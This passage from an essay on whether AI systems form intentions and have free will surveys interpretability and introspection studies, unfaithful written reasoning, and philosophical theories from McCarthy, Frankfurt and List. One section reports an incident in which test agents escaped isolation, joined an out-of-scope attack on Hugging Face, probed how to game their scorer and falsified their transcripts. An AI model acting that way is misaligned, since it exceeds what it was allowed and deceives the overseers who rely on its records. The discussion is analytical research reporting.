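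To check, the researchers used a second network that describes the model's activity using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line in "habit" instead and changed the words before it to fit. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other couplets, it ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, as when it put "a lone white rabbit" in a couplet about moonlight.

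On Davidson's view, this is the right kind of evidence, because it identifies an internal state and shows that changing the state changes the action. The state also plays one of the roles that Bratman assigns to intentions, since it guides the model's search for words that lead up to "rabbit". It is less clear whether it plays the others. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, which looks more like a shortlist than a settled decision. The state had to last for only one line, and nobody tested whether it would survive an interruption. It can reasonably be called an intention for the very near future, but it has little of the commitment that a traveller has to a flight on Friday.

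As Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?*, the Anthropic researchers acknowledged that they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. Their method may have missed some features, or Claude may often write without a plan.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment on four families of models that anyone can download, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between couplets with different rhymes, and added that difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Across the models, this could change the rhyme several words later. A similar change could alter the answer to a question.

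A model can also contain information about a rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of models at more than ten sizes. In all three, they could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, and this became easier as the models got larger. They then replaced that activity to see whether the rhyme would change, and found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it. Finding a plan-like state in a network is therefore not enough to show that the state causes the network's behaviour.

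It is also unclear whether the models choose the earlier words to suit the rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) strengthened the features for a different rhyme in Qwen-3 models. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed both the final word and the words before it. They then gave a model those altered words without changing its internal activity, and in nearly 60% of cases it returned to the original rhyme. The altered words had therefore done little to prepare for the new rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lacked strong planning of this kind.

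*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* defines a model as planning only if the same internal state helps cause both the planned word and the words that lead up to it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a state that represents "accountant" can make a model write "an" instead of "a" before that word. When writing couplets, models often select a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

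Jacopin's own results are the most negative. He tested four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Changing the features for a rhyme affected the output only when he made the change at or just before the end of the prompt, where the model was about to write the word. When he inserted a word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, that word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. When he replaced all of the model's activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he made no replacement.

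Jacopin describes this as a limit on the original finding and does not claim to refute it. His models are at least hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and he had to search for features with a different method that favours features for saying a word immediately. His results may also be compatible with those of Maar and colleagues, who sometimes intervened on the last word of the first line rather than on the line break. Together, the replications suggest that larger models commonly choose a rhyme in advance but less commonly compose a whole line around it.

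### Did you mean to say that?

A state that guides what Claude writes might be an intention even if Claude doesn't represent it as one. Representing it as an intention would be part of a self-model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first released by Anthropic in 2025, that looked for this representation by inserting words Claude hadn't generated into its responses.

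In one test, an experimenter shows Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind. He then writes an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer and asks whether Claude meant to say it or it was an accident. Claude usually replies that it was an accident.

Lindsey next recorded Claude's activity when someone had just asked about bread, and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for the concept of bread. He added this pattern to Claude's activity while it was reading the sentence, before the forced answer. Claude now tended to accept "bread" as the word it had meant to say.

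He repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Inserting the concept of a different word had less effect, so interference alone doesn't explain the result. Inserting the right concept after the forced answer didn't have a similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in several other Claude models.

Claude seems to use a trace of its earlier activity to decide whether a word was its own. If it had only reread the conversation and inferred what it would probably have said, the insertion should have made no difference, because the text was the same. This trace is roughly the record of past intents that Pearl and Mackenzie thought a machine would need, and Claude uses it much as Anscombe's shopper uses his list.

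The same experiment can be read as confabulation, which is making up an explanation and believing it. The experimenter, not Claude, wrote the word "bread" in both conditions. After the insertion, Claude claimed that it had intended the answer and invented a story about why the word had come to mind. Claude stuck to its story in one case where it was plausible, but the story about "bread" was so odd that Claude backed away from it.

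The insertion may have given Claude the intention it claimed. If the pattern would have made it say "bread" when answering freely, its claim was partly right. Lindsey's other results make this less certain. When he asked Claude which word it was thinking about, it often named the inserted concept, but this worked best when he inserted the pattern about two thirds of the way through the network. The forced-word effect was strongest a little over halfway through and was weak at the later point.

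A concept can also be active without any intention to say it. Lindsey told Claude to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, and found the pattern for aquariums in its internal activity. In Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded by the last layer of the network, so it had no real effect on what Claude wrote. A trace of "bread" may therefore show only that the concept was active, not that Claude intended to say the word. The safest conclusion is that Claude's judgment about what it intended depends on its own past states, though its explanation of why it had that intention may not depend on them.

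### Noticing an inserted thought

In another experiment, Lindsey told Claude that he might insert "thoughts" into its activity, and asked whether it noticed any. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named an inserted concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey counted a success only if Claude reported the thought before using the word for it, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output. The insertions didn't make Claude say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreeing.

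Claude failed on most trials. When it succeeded, it often also described the thought as "overly intense" or out of place, but Lindsey warns that Claude may have made up these details.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass this test just by noticing that something is unusual. They added a condition in which they didn't alter the model's activity but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected insertions much as Claude had, but they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had been manipulated. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

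Some researchers argue that even a perfect score would not show that a model represents its own states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeded some threshold, and it would be right every time without representing anything about its own states. Researchers would also need to find the mechanism in the model that represents them.

Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic has the necessary access. Their objection is strong against the claim that a model recognises that a concept has been inserted, but weaker against the forced-word experiment, where the effect depended on which concept Lindsey inserted and when. That experiment remains the better evidence that a language model has any model of its own intentions, though it concerns what the model was about to say a moment earlier, not a plan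 for later.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for their answers and almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and co-authors added hints about the answer to their questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

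A model can also do a task correctly but misdescribe how it did it. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Inside the network, one set of features estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit. Asked how it got the answer, Claude says it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Claude presumably learned this explanation from how people explain addition, while training gave it a different way to add. Lindsey counts such cases as failures of accuracy.

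People also often give false explanations of their own behaviour, as Singh and colleagues point out. So a model that gives a false explanation may still have had a reason for what it did, but asking it isn't a reliable way to find out.

Some results are more encouraging. Lindsey describes work by Plunkett and co-authors, who trained versions of GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the features of each option, such as caring twice as much about a flat's size as about its rent. The models could then report their weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't have guessed them from what people usually prefer. Other researchers trained models to take risks, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking.

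But knowing what one generally cares about is different from knowing why one did a particular thing. The woman who opened the window could know that she liked both cool air and the busker's music without knowing which made her open it. Lindsey also reports an experiment in which models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would follow. All of them did only slightly better than chance.

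Written reasoning can still help produce an action. In the "monkey" game, GPT-4 could read its earlier reasoning when it wrote its next message, so a plan in that reasoning could influence the message. As with a coding agent's to-do list, a researcher can test for this influence by altering the text. If the behaviour changes to match, the written plan is evidence of an intention for the future. If altering an explanation has no effect on behaviour, the explanation is mainly evidence of how the model has learned to explain itself.

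### What were the agents after?

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's AI agents that were being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their conclusions.

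In the test, each agent had to retrieve a particular piece of data to prove it had exploited a software weakness, and an automated scorer checked the result. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The order of events supports this. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they didn't rely on this method, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully at once.

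The situation closely resembled Ward and colleagues' test. The agents were already sure they had the answers and still carried on, so having the answers was not a sufficient reason for what they did next. The explanation also depends on what the agents believed, because the attack would have seemed pointless to an investigator who considered only how the scorer really worked.

The investigators drew on more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. This material contains evidence of intentions for the future as well as the aim behind the attack. One agent decided that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", and then sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, 9 of the agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments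 whose results would help the group. Bratman argued that one use of intentions is to let agents coordinate, and these agents relied on one another's plans for days.

There is also evidence of choice. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but joined it anyway. One agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

These records have limits as evidence. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data also left out a small part of the communication. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning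 the investigators could quote word for word. METR states that the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

The agents' messages to each other are probably more trustworthy than explanations given afterwards would have been. An agent that wanted help had to tell the others what it was trying to do, and they acted on what it told them, so the evidence about the group's aim is fairly strong. The evidence about why any particular agent joined is weaker, because it comes largely from that agent's own written reasoning.

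## Is it free will to form an intention and then choose accordingly?

Many of the AI agents that learned of the attack on Hugging Face joined it, and at least one refused. If each formed an intention and then chose accordingly, each may seem to have acted of its own free will. On this view, an agent has free will if it forms an intention to do X and then chooses X.

No well-known theory of free will requires only that an agent form an intention and then choose accordingly. Information Philosopher's *Two Stage Models* quotes a passage that comes close, in which a person knows he is free because he knows inwardly that he is doing what he intends. But that is a claim about how people know they are free, and the passage also assumes that physical conditions leave more than one outcome possible. The idea is still worth testing because the better theories disagree mainly about what else free will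 requires.

### Is forming the intention already a choice?

In a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), Mele again describes a decision as a momentary act of forming an intention. Suppose the traveller decides on Monday to fly to Lisbon. For that decision to be free under the formula, she must already have intended to decide on Lisbon. If she also formed that intention by deciding, she needs an even earlier one, and so on without end.

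Aristotle faced a similar difficulty. He held that a person's character shapes what she does, which suggests that she isn't responsible for her actions, since she can't control her character at the moment of choice. He answered that her earlier choices helped form her character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this plausible but adds that it seems to "pass the buck", because her character at the time also shaped those earlier choices.

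If forming an intention and choosing accordingly is enough for free will, however the intention arose, then the gambler who heads for machine M1 because of drink and blinking lights, and then plays it, is free. So is an addict who plans all day to take a drug and then takes it. If these people aren't free, free will must depend on something else, such as how they formed the intention or whether they could still drop it.

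### A climber who lets go

The formula also leaves open how the intention leads to the act. Davidson's climber drops his companion's rope by accident, because the thought of letting go upsets him. In a variant, he forms the intention to let go in a minute, but forming it makes his hands shake and he drops the rope at once. His intention caused him to do what he intended, but he didn't do it freely or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

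One could answer that the climber only intended to let go and never chose to. But we can change the story so that his intention frightens him, and in his confusion he chooses to let go because he thinks the rope is a snake. To exclude this case, "accordingly" has to mean that the intention leads to the choice in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what that is.

The same thing could happen to the garden robot if writing "run the sprinkler at six" on its list caused a power surge that opened the valve. Both cases seem to lack guidance. Suppes (1994), in *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will*, points out that people continually correct their movements by what they perceive. A tennis player running back for a lob adjusts his steps to the ball, and we explain this by what he is trying to do. The climber's shaking hands don't adjust to anything, so if the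 rope caught on his glove, they would do nothing to free it.

Suppes thought that ordinary intentional actions are one of the strongest arguments for free will, whether or not the events around them are deterministic. Guiding one's actions seems necessary for free will, but it isn't enough, because a heat-seeking missile also corrects its course.

### Comparing the consequences

Determinism is roughly the claim that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that will happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, gives a compatibilist theory simple enough to program. In this theory, an agent first works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to, and then does the one whose result it prefers.

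For two actions, a1 and a2, in a situation s, he writes:

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

The first line means that the actor does whatever it chooses. The second means that it chooses a1 if it prefers the result of a1, and otherwise chooses a2. In McCarthy's example, greedy John can get $2 million by doing A1 or $1 million by doing A2, and he prefers more money, so he does A1. His choice is fully determined, but he makes it by comparing two possible results, one of which never happens.

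McCarthy thinks people feel free because they are aware of the stage at which they have identified their options but haven't yet chosen one. But an agent can have free will in his sense without being aware of it, and he says present chess programs do.

In McCarthy's theory, whether an agent has free will depends on how it selects its actions as well as on what it does. Two noughts-and-crosses programs could make the same moves, one by looking ahead at the results and the other by looking up each position in a table. Only the first would have free will in McCarthy's sense. By the same standard, the model-based garden robot has free will and the model-free robot doesn't.

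McCarthy suggests a way to test whether apes can predict the results of their actions. An ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf, and the prize bounces off six baffles and lands near either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. If an ape trains on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, it has probably learned to predict where the prize will go.

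This theory avoids the regress because the agent doesn't need to make a free choice before the comparison. It also drops the intention, since greedy John never settles on A1 in advance. But it implies that people have no free will when they act from habit. McCarthy accepts this and notes that the purpose of practice is often to replace deliberate comparison with an automatic response. Still, it is hard to believe that someone who unlocks her office door without thinking has no free will, since she could easily have stopped and gone home.

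### "I can, but I won't"

In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) tried to explain how a deterministic machine can have the ability to do something it won't do. He uses the phrase "I can, but I won't", which he credits to Sarah McCarthy.

McCarthy describes a machine with three parts that send each other signals. Part 2 starts at 0 and adds up whatever it receives. Part 1 is going to send it a 2, so part 2 will jump straight to 2. It can never decrease, so it will never be at 1. To find out what part 1 *can* do, McCarthy disconnects its output and considers what would happen if other signals came down the same wire. A signal of 1 would put part 2 at 1. So part 1 can put part 2 at 1, but it won't. Part 3 can't put part 2 at 1, whatever it sends, because the 2 from part 1 will still arrive.

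Disconnecting the wire is an intervention in the sense of Pearl's causal models. McCarthy thinks a program should reason about its own options in this way, since it hasn't yet worked out what it will do.

The answer depends on which signals we imagine replacing when we ask what a person can do. If we replace the signals to a woman's joints, she can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take her over it. If we replace the signals from her nerves to her muscles, she can't do that, but she can ride a unicycle even if she has never learned. If we replace signals further in, where she makes her decisions, she can't dial a secret telephone number that she doesn't know. With a narrow enough notion of "can", she can do only what she actually does. McCarthy thinks that several of these notions are useful and that we shouldn't look for a single best one.

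An incompatibilist, who thinks that determinism rules out free will, will object that nobody actually replaced the signal. Given the real past, part 1 was always going to send a 2. McCarthy would have to reply that "can" never meant "can, given everything about the past and my own state". That seems right about most everyday uses. When we say that a woman can swim but is sitting on the beach, we aren't saying that the laws of nature leave it open whether she gets in.

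### "You should have passed me the ball"

Pearl, more confident than most philosophers, said in a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, that there will "absolutely" be robots with free will. He thinks evolution gave people the sensation of free will because it serves some computational purpose, and that engineers need to find out what it is.

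He expects the first evidence to come from how robots talk to one another. If robots playing football start to say "You should have passed me the ball", they are treating a teammate as able to control whatever urge made it do something else. He expects the next evidence to be that the robots play better.

Pearl moves quickly from free will to the sensation of free will, which people could have even if free will were an illusion. His conversational test has also become too easy to pass. A language model trained on enough match reports can produce "you should have passed" without modelling what the other robot could have done. The second part of his test, whether the team improves, is better because that requires the robot that receives the criticism to use it to change how it selects actions.

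### Wanting one's own will to be as it is

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained free will through people's attitudes to their own desires in his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". He calls the desire that actually moves someone to act her *will*. People also have desires about their desires, called second-order desires, such as wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves them. In Frankfurt's view, someone has free will if she is free to have the will she wants.

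Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants to act on the desire to abstain, but he acts on the craving instead. He may form an intention to buy the drug and carry it out carefully, so he is free according to the simple formula. According to Frankfurt's theory he isn't, because he acts on a desire that he doesn't want to act on. A "wanton" addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, so under Frankfurt's theory he doesn't have free will either.

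This theory can also lead to a regress. If a person has to endorse a desire through a higher desire, she might have to endorse the higher one too. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are just more desires, with no special authority to represent the person, and he appealed to her considered values instead. Frankfurt thought a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires. Later he put more weight on what she cares about.

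An agent needs a self-model to have free will in Frankfurt's sense. A garden robot could have a drive to keep the grass wet, a drive to save its battery, and a rule that the grass should come first. If a fault makes the battery drive override the rule, the robot is a little like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The hardest objection is that the rule is only another number set by a programmer. Dennett was less troubled. He imagined creatures without consciousness that could evaluate themselves and respond to reasons, and suggested that freedom depends on those abilities.

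### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List has developed the most detailed account of free will in AI. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he argues that free will requires three things of an agent: intentional agency (acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires), alternative possibilities (having more than one possible course of action) and causal control (controlling what it does through those states).

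To decide whether a system meets the conditions for free will, List asks whether we can best explain its behaviour by assuming that it does. This method comes from Dennett's intentional stance, but List treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, and not as what agency consists in.

Critics doubt that language models have beliefs, since a model may give inconsistent answers to different users and may only be reproducing statistical patterns. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, so training could produce them as a by-product. Whether it has is an empirical question. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably represent places and times. These neurons are better evidence for beliefs than for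 desires, and an intentional agent needs both.

A political scientist who explains why someone voted for a party assumes that the voter could have voted for another, compared the parties in light of her goals, and chose on that basis. List concludes that anyone who explains a system as an intentional agent assumes that it has alternatives. He thinks that if we can't do without such explanations, we have reason to believe in the alternatives, much as physicists have reason to believe in gravity.

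The comparison with gravity isn't entirely convincing. A physicist who leaves out gravity gets the wrong predictions, but a political scientist might not get any predictions wrong by assuming that voters always do what they most prefer and leaving out whether they could have done otherwise.

### Does freedom need alternatives?

Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done otherwise. In a typical version of his cases, a man called Black wants Jones to vote a certain way and has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign of choosing to vote the other way, the device will make him vote as Black wants. Jones votes that way for his own reasons, so the device does nothing. He couldn't have voted differently, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without the device.

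Dennett used Martin Luther to make a similar point. When Luther refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church, he is supposed to have said that he could do no other, yet we regard his refusal as free. List replies that Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not willing to do.

This answer works for Luther but not for Jones, because Jones's values aren't what stops him from voting differently. Some philosophers reply that Jones still has a small alternative, since he could have shown the sign that triggers the device. Others point out that Frankfurt's argument is about responsibility, so one could accept it and still deny that Jones had free will. List's definition is compatible with the second reply, although List thinks that moral responsibility requires free will.

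### What it takes to be in control

List explains causal control with two counterfactuals. An intention is a "difference-making cause" of an action if both are true:

1. If the agent did not have the intention, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had the intention in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

His example is raising an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He wouldn't raise it without the intention to vote "yes", and with that intention he would raise it even if he were sitting in a different chair.

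These conditions explain why the intention can be the cause even though neurons move the arm. Many slightly different patterns of electrical charge can store the entry "water the tomatoes" in the robot's list. If the exact pattern had been a little different, the entry would still have been there and the robot would still have gone to the tap, so the first counterfactual is false of the exact pattern. It is true of the entry, because the robot would have stayed where it was without that entry.

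Suppressing the state that led Claude to write "rabbit" changed how the line ended, so that state passes part of this test. Some smaller models may have no such state.

List's conditions don't fully handle the climber, though. If he is so nervous that forming the intention to let go would always loosen his grip, both counterfactuals are true and he still isn't in control. They would have to include something like Suppes's point about guidance. Black's device creates the opposite problem. If Jones hadn't intended to vote as he did, the device would have made him do it anyway, so the first counterfactual is false even though his intention seems to have caused his vote. List says to hold other things fixed, which could perhaps include the device staying off, but then it is unclear why we shouldn't also hold that fixed when asking whether Jones had an alternative.

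If List is even roughly right, forming an intention and choosing accordingly is neither sufficient nor necessary for free will. Someone can do both without having had any alternative, and a woman who waves back at a friend can act freely without first forming an intention to wave.

In a 2025 article, Frank Martela applied List's earlier work to current systems and argued that agents built on language models have "functional free will", as distinct from physical free will. List agrees with much of this but does not claim that current systems already have free will. He also rejects Martela's distinction because it could suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind. In his view, free will is a property of agents, not of their physical parts, so the term "physical free will" is meaningless.

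### Determined circuits and open choices

List's condition about alternatives seems to exclude any system that runs on deterministic circuits, because each state of the circuits allows only one next state. He answers that a system can be determined at the level of its circuits and still have alternatives at the level of its choices.

Suppose the garden robot has an empty tank and rates the barrel and the tap as equally good. It breaks the tie with the last digit of its internal clock.

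| Last digit of the clock | The robot's beliefs and goals | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Even | The tank is empty and both sources are equally good | Goes to the barrel |
| Odd | The tank is empty and both sources are equally good | Goes to the tap |

Only one action is possible if we describe the robot in full, including its clock, but both are possible if we describe only its beliefs and goals, because the two rows are the same at that level. List thinks that questions about what an agent can do belong to the level of beliefs and goals. On his view, an agent has alternatives if the best explanation at that level leaves more than one action possible, whatever is true of its circuits.

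List would say that we were right to ignore the clock because it is not part of the robot's reasons, just as we leave out individual neurons when we explain a vote. This would be his answer to the objection that the choice looks open only because we ignored the clock.

A more serious difficulty is that the example works because of the tie. If the barrel is closer, the robot's beliefs and goals favour it, and a robot that always does what it rates best will go there. Its choice is then determined at both levels. List does say that a predictable choice can be free. He dislikes alcohol and never orders it in restaurants, but he says he could order wine. He surely could, but the difference between levels doesn't explain why, since his preferences already settle what he will order. His claim that he could order wine depends on his other argument, that we can't explain a choice without assuming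 there were options.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* describes a related confusion, which is to infer that someone *must* order juice tomorrow from the fact that she will. Incompatibilists don't need this inference, because they worry about what the past and the laws of nature make inevitable. In a recent survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists.

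Randomness adds little to the case that an AI agent has free will. Language models usually select their words partly at random, so the prompt often doesn't fix their output. But McCarthy thought it makes no difference to free will whether a system is probabilistic, and some critics deny that sampling a word is choosing.

### The chess program and the thermostat

McCarthy ascribes a minimal kind of free will to chess programs because they consider alternative moves and their consequences, but List thinks this is an over-interpretation. We can describe a chess program as a function that takes each position to the next one, without mentioning goals or choices. Similarly, we can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating, but a mechanical description works just as well and is simpler. List therefore ascribes free will only where viewing the system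 as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation.

This seems right about the thermostat but is less convincing about chess, because nobody can write out the function List describes. McCarthy notes that programmers have made lookup tables for endgames with up to five pieces, but that a table for the whole game is infeasible. In practice, the only way to specify the function is to say that the program makes the move it scores highest, which already refers to the program's goal. List acknowledges this objection in a footnote.

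List's test also seems to depend on who is explaining the behavior. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who can predict a chess program's move from its electronic state. They might be able to predict people the same way, and then they wouldn't need to treat anyone as an agent. List could answer that agency is real whether or not the Martians need to mention it, and that they would still miss a simpler explanation of why people vote as they do. But then he can't deny that a chess program is an agent merely because someone could describe it without mentioning its goals.

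McCarthy's view that free will comes in degrees makes this dispute less important. He says a car has none, a chess program has a little and a person has a lot. A person can compare the results of her options in detail, whereas a chess program typically compares only their scores. She can also think about her set of options as a whole and act to enlarge it, for example by learning mathematics to have a wider choice of jobs. List also allows that judgements of free will may come in degrees. A chess program would then be near the bottom of the scale, and it wouldn't matter much whether we said it had "very little" free will or "none".

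### Acting only when prompted

Many AI systems do nothing until someone gives them a task. A self-driving car, for example, goes nowhere until a passenger names a destination. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that we should therefore see such machines as collaborating with the people who start and supervise them, rather than acting on their own.

List replies that a system can have free will while it carries out a task, even if it is inactive the rest of the time, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for months and decides how to respond to threats that nobody defined in advance.

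The reply is persuasive, because being asked to do something doesn't usually make a person unfree. An employee who does nothing until her manager assigns her a project still makes many choices while working on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also started with assigned tasks, but those tasks didn't include the attack. Nyholm's point matters more for deciding who else is responsible, since a supervisor who starts an agent may share the blame for what it does, whether or not the agent chose freely.

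### When people say that a robot is free

List separates free will from consciousness, which requires that there be something it is like to be the system. In his view, a being without experiences could still meet his three conditions for free will, while a being that had experiences but didn't choose or control anything would not. Many people seem to connect free will and consciousness more closely.

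Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall tested this in another chapter of the book by Feltz and colleagues. They built on a study by Joshua Shepherd, in which people read about Sal, a humanlike robot who either stole or returned a wallet. People were more likely to call Sal free and responsible if they were told that such robots have conscious experiences.

In their first study, Nahmias and his co-authors analysed answers from 324 American undergraduates. Some read about robots that look and act so much like humans that only something like an X-ray can tell them apart. One robot yells when a car door shuts on its hand, and another hesitates between two boxes of cereal. These students read either that the robots learn from experience or that programmers had given them everything they need to know. A control group read about humans doing the same things. Everyone then rated statements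 such as "These robots have free will" on a scale from 1 to 7.

The students thought the robots had much less free will than the humans, although both behaved identically. Whether the robots learned or ran on fixed programs made no detectable difference. Students who thought the robots were conscious also considered them freer, but this doesn't show which belief led to the other.

The second study therefore directly varied whether the robots were described as conscious, with 278 students in the final sample. Half read that the robots actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions, and half read that the robots only appear to. Students rated the conscious robots as freer, but the difference was small and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

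Nahmias and colleagues then examined what explained the difference. Describing the robots as conscious raised ratings of free will by 0.31. It also raised ratings of three other capacities, some more closely related to free will than others.

| Capacity | Effect of describing the robots as conscious | Link from this capacity to free will | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral emotions, such as guilt and pride | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
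| Basic emotions, such as fear and happiness | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Sensations, such as smells and sounds | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The two kinds of emotion account for most of the effect. The description changed ratings of sensation the most, but those ratings were not significantly linked to free will. Nahmias and his co-authors suggest that people see an agent as free only if things can matter to it, which they think requires feeling. This resembles Frankfurt's later emphasis on caring.

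The experimenters didn't vary the emotions separately, so some students may have credited a robot with guilt because they already thought of it as free. The participants were also mostly women of about 20 at one university. Even a large effect would be evidence only about when people ascribe free will. List could accept the result and say that people expect free will and feelings to go together because the free agents they usually meet have feelings.

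### Freedom and blame

Students in the second study didn't consider the conscious robots significantly more responsible, even though they considered them freer. This differs from Shepherd's result, but it fits List's view that moral responsibility requires the ability to think about right and wrong as well as free will. List thinks that great apes probably have free will but largely lack this ability, so we don't blame a chimpanzee for theft. McCarthy also leaves praise and blame out of his simple theory, and says he doesn't know whether all praise or blame for robots is artificial.

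Frankfurt's cases make it harder to claim that responsibility requires free will. He describes a willing addict who can't resist the drug but is glad to have the craving. Frankfurt says that this man's will isn't free, because the craving would make him take the drug whatever he wanted, but that he is still responsible for taking it. Anyone who agrees about the willing addict, or about Jones and the hidden device, has to give up either List's claim that responsibility requires free will or his claim that free will requires alternatives.

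## Is an AI's intention merely encoded by its makers?

Someone who watches the garden robot turn from the empty barrel to the tap might say that it doesn't really intend to water the tomatoes, because its makers merely encoded that intention. This could mean that the intention is just a physical state, that the makers chose it, that its content comes from the people who interpret it, or that the robot has no commitment of its own to carrying it out. These claims need separate answers because, for example, a trained system could have a goal that nobody chose and still not be committed to it in any sense that matters for blame.

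### Only a pattern of numbers

The robot stores "water the tomatoes" as a pattern of electrical charge, and Claude's plan to rhyme with "rabbit" is a pattern of numbers in a network. The German philosopher Leibniz argued that machinery can't explain thought. He imagined a visitor walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill, who would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. Similarly, an engineer who searched the robot's memory would find charges but no intention.

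But a surgeon who looked inside the traveller's brain would find neurons and no plan to visit Lisbon. If the argument shows that the robot has no intentions, it also shows that her brain has none. Leibniz could accept that, because he didn't think minds were material. Anyone who thinks that brains produce intentions needs a different argument to show that the robot has none.

The American philosopher John Searle held that brains produce minds through their particular biology, and that a computer can at most simulate this, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. But some simulations do produce the real thing. For example, a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really adds. If intentions are whatever settles an agent on a plan and guides its search for means, as Bratman thought, intending is more like adding, because the robot's entry really does send it to the tap. If intending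 requires understanding or experience, the computer may only be simulating it.

An intention can be physical and still be genuine. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models lack the kind of agency that responsibility requires, but he allows that a physical system could have genuine intentionality.

### What the makers wrote and what training produced

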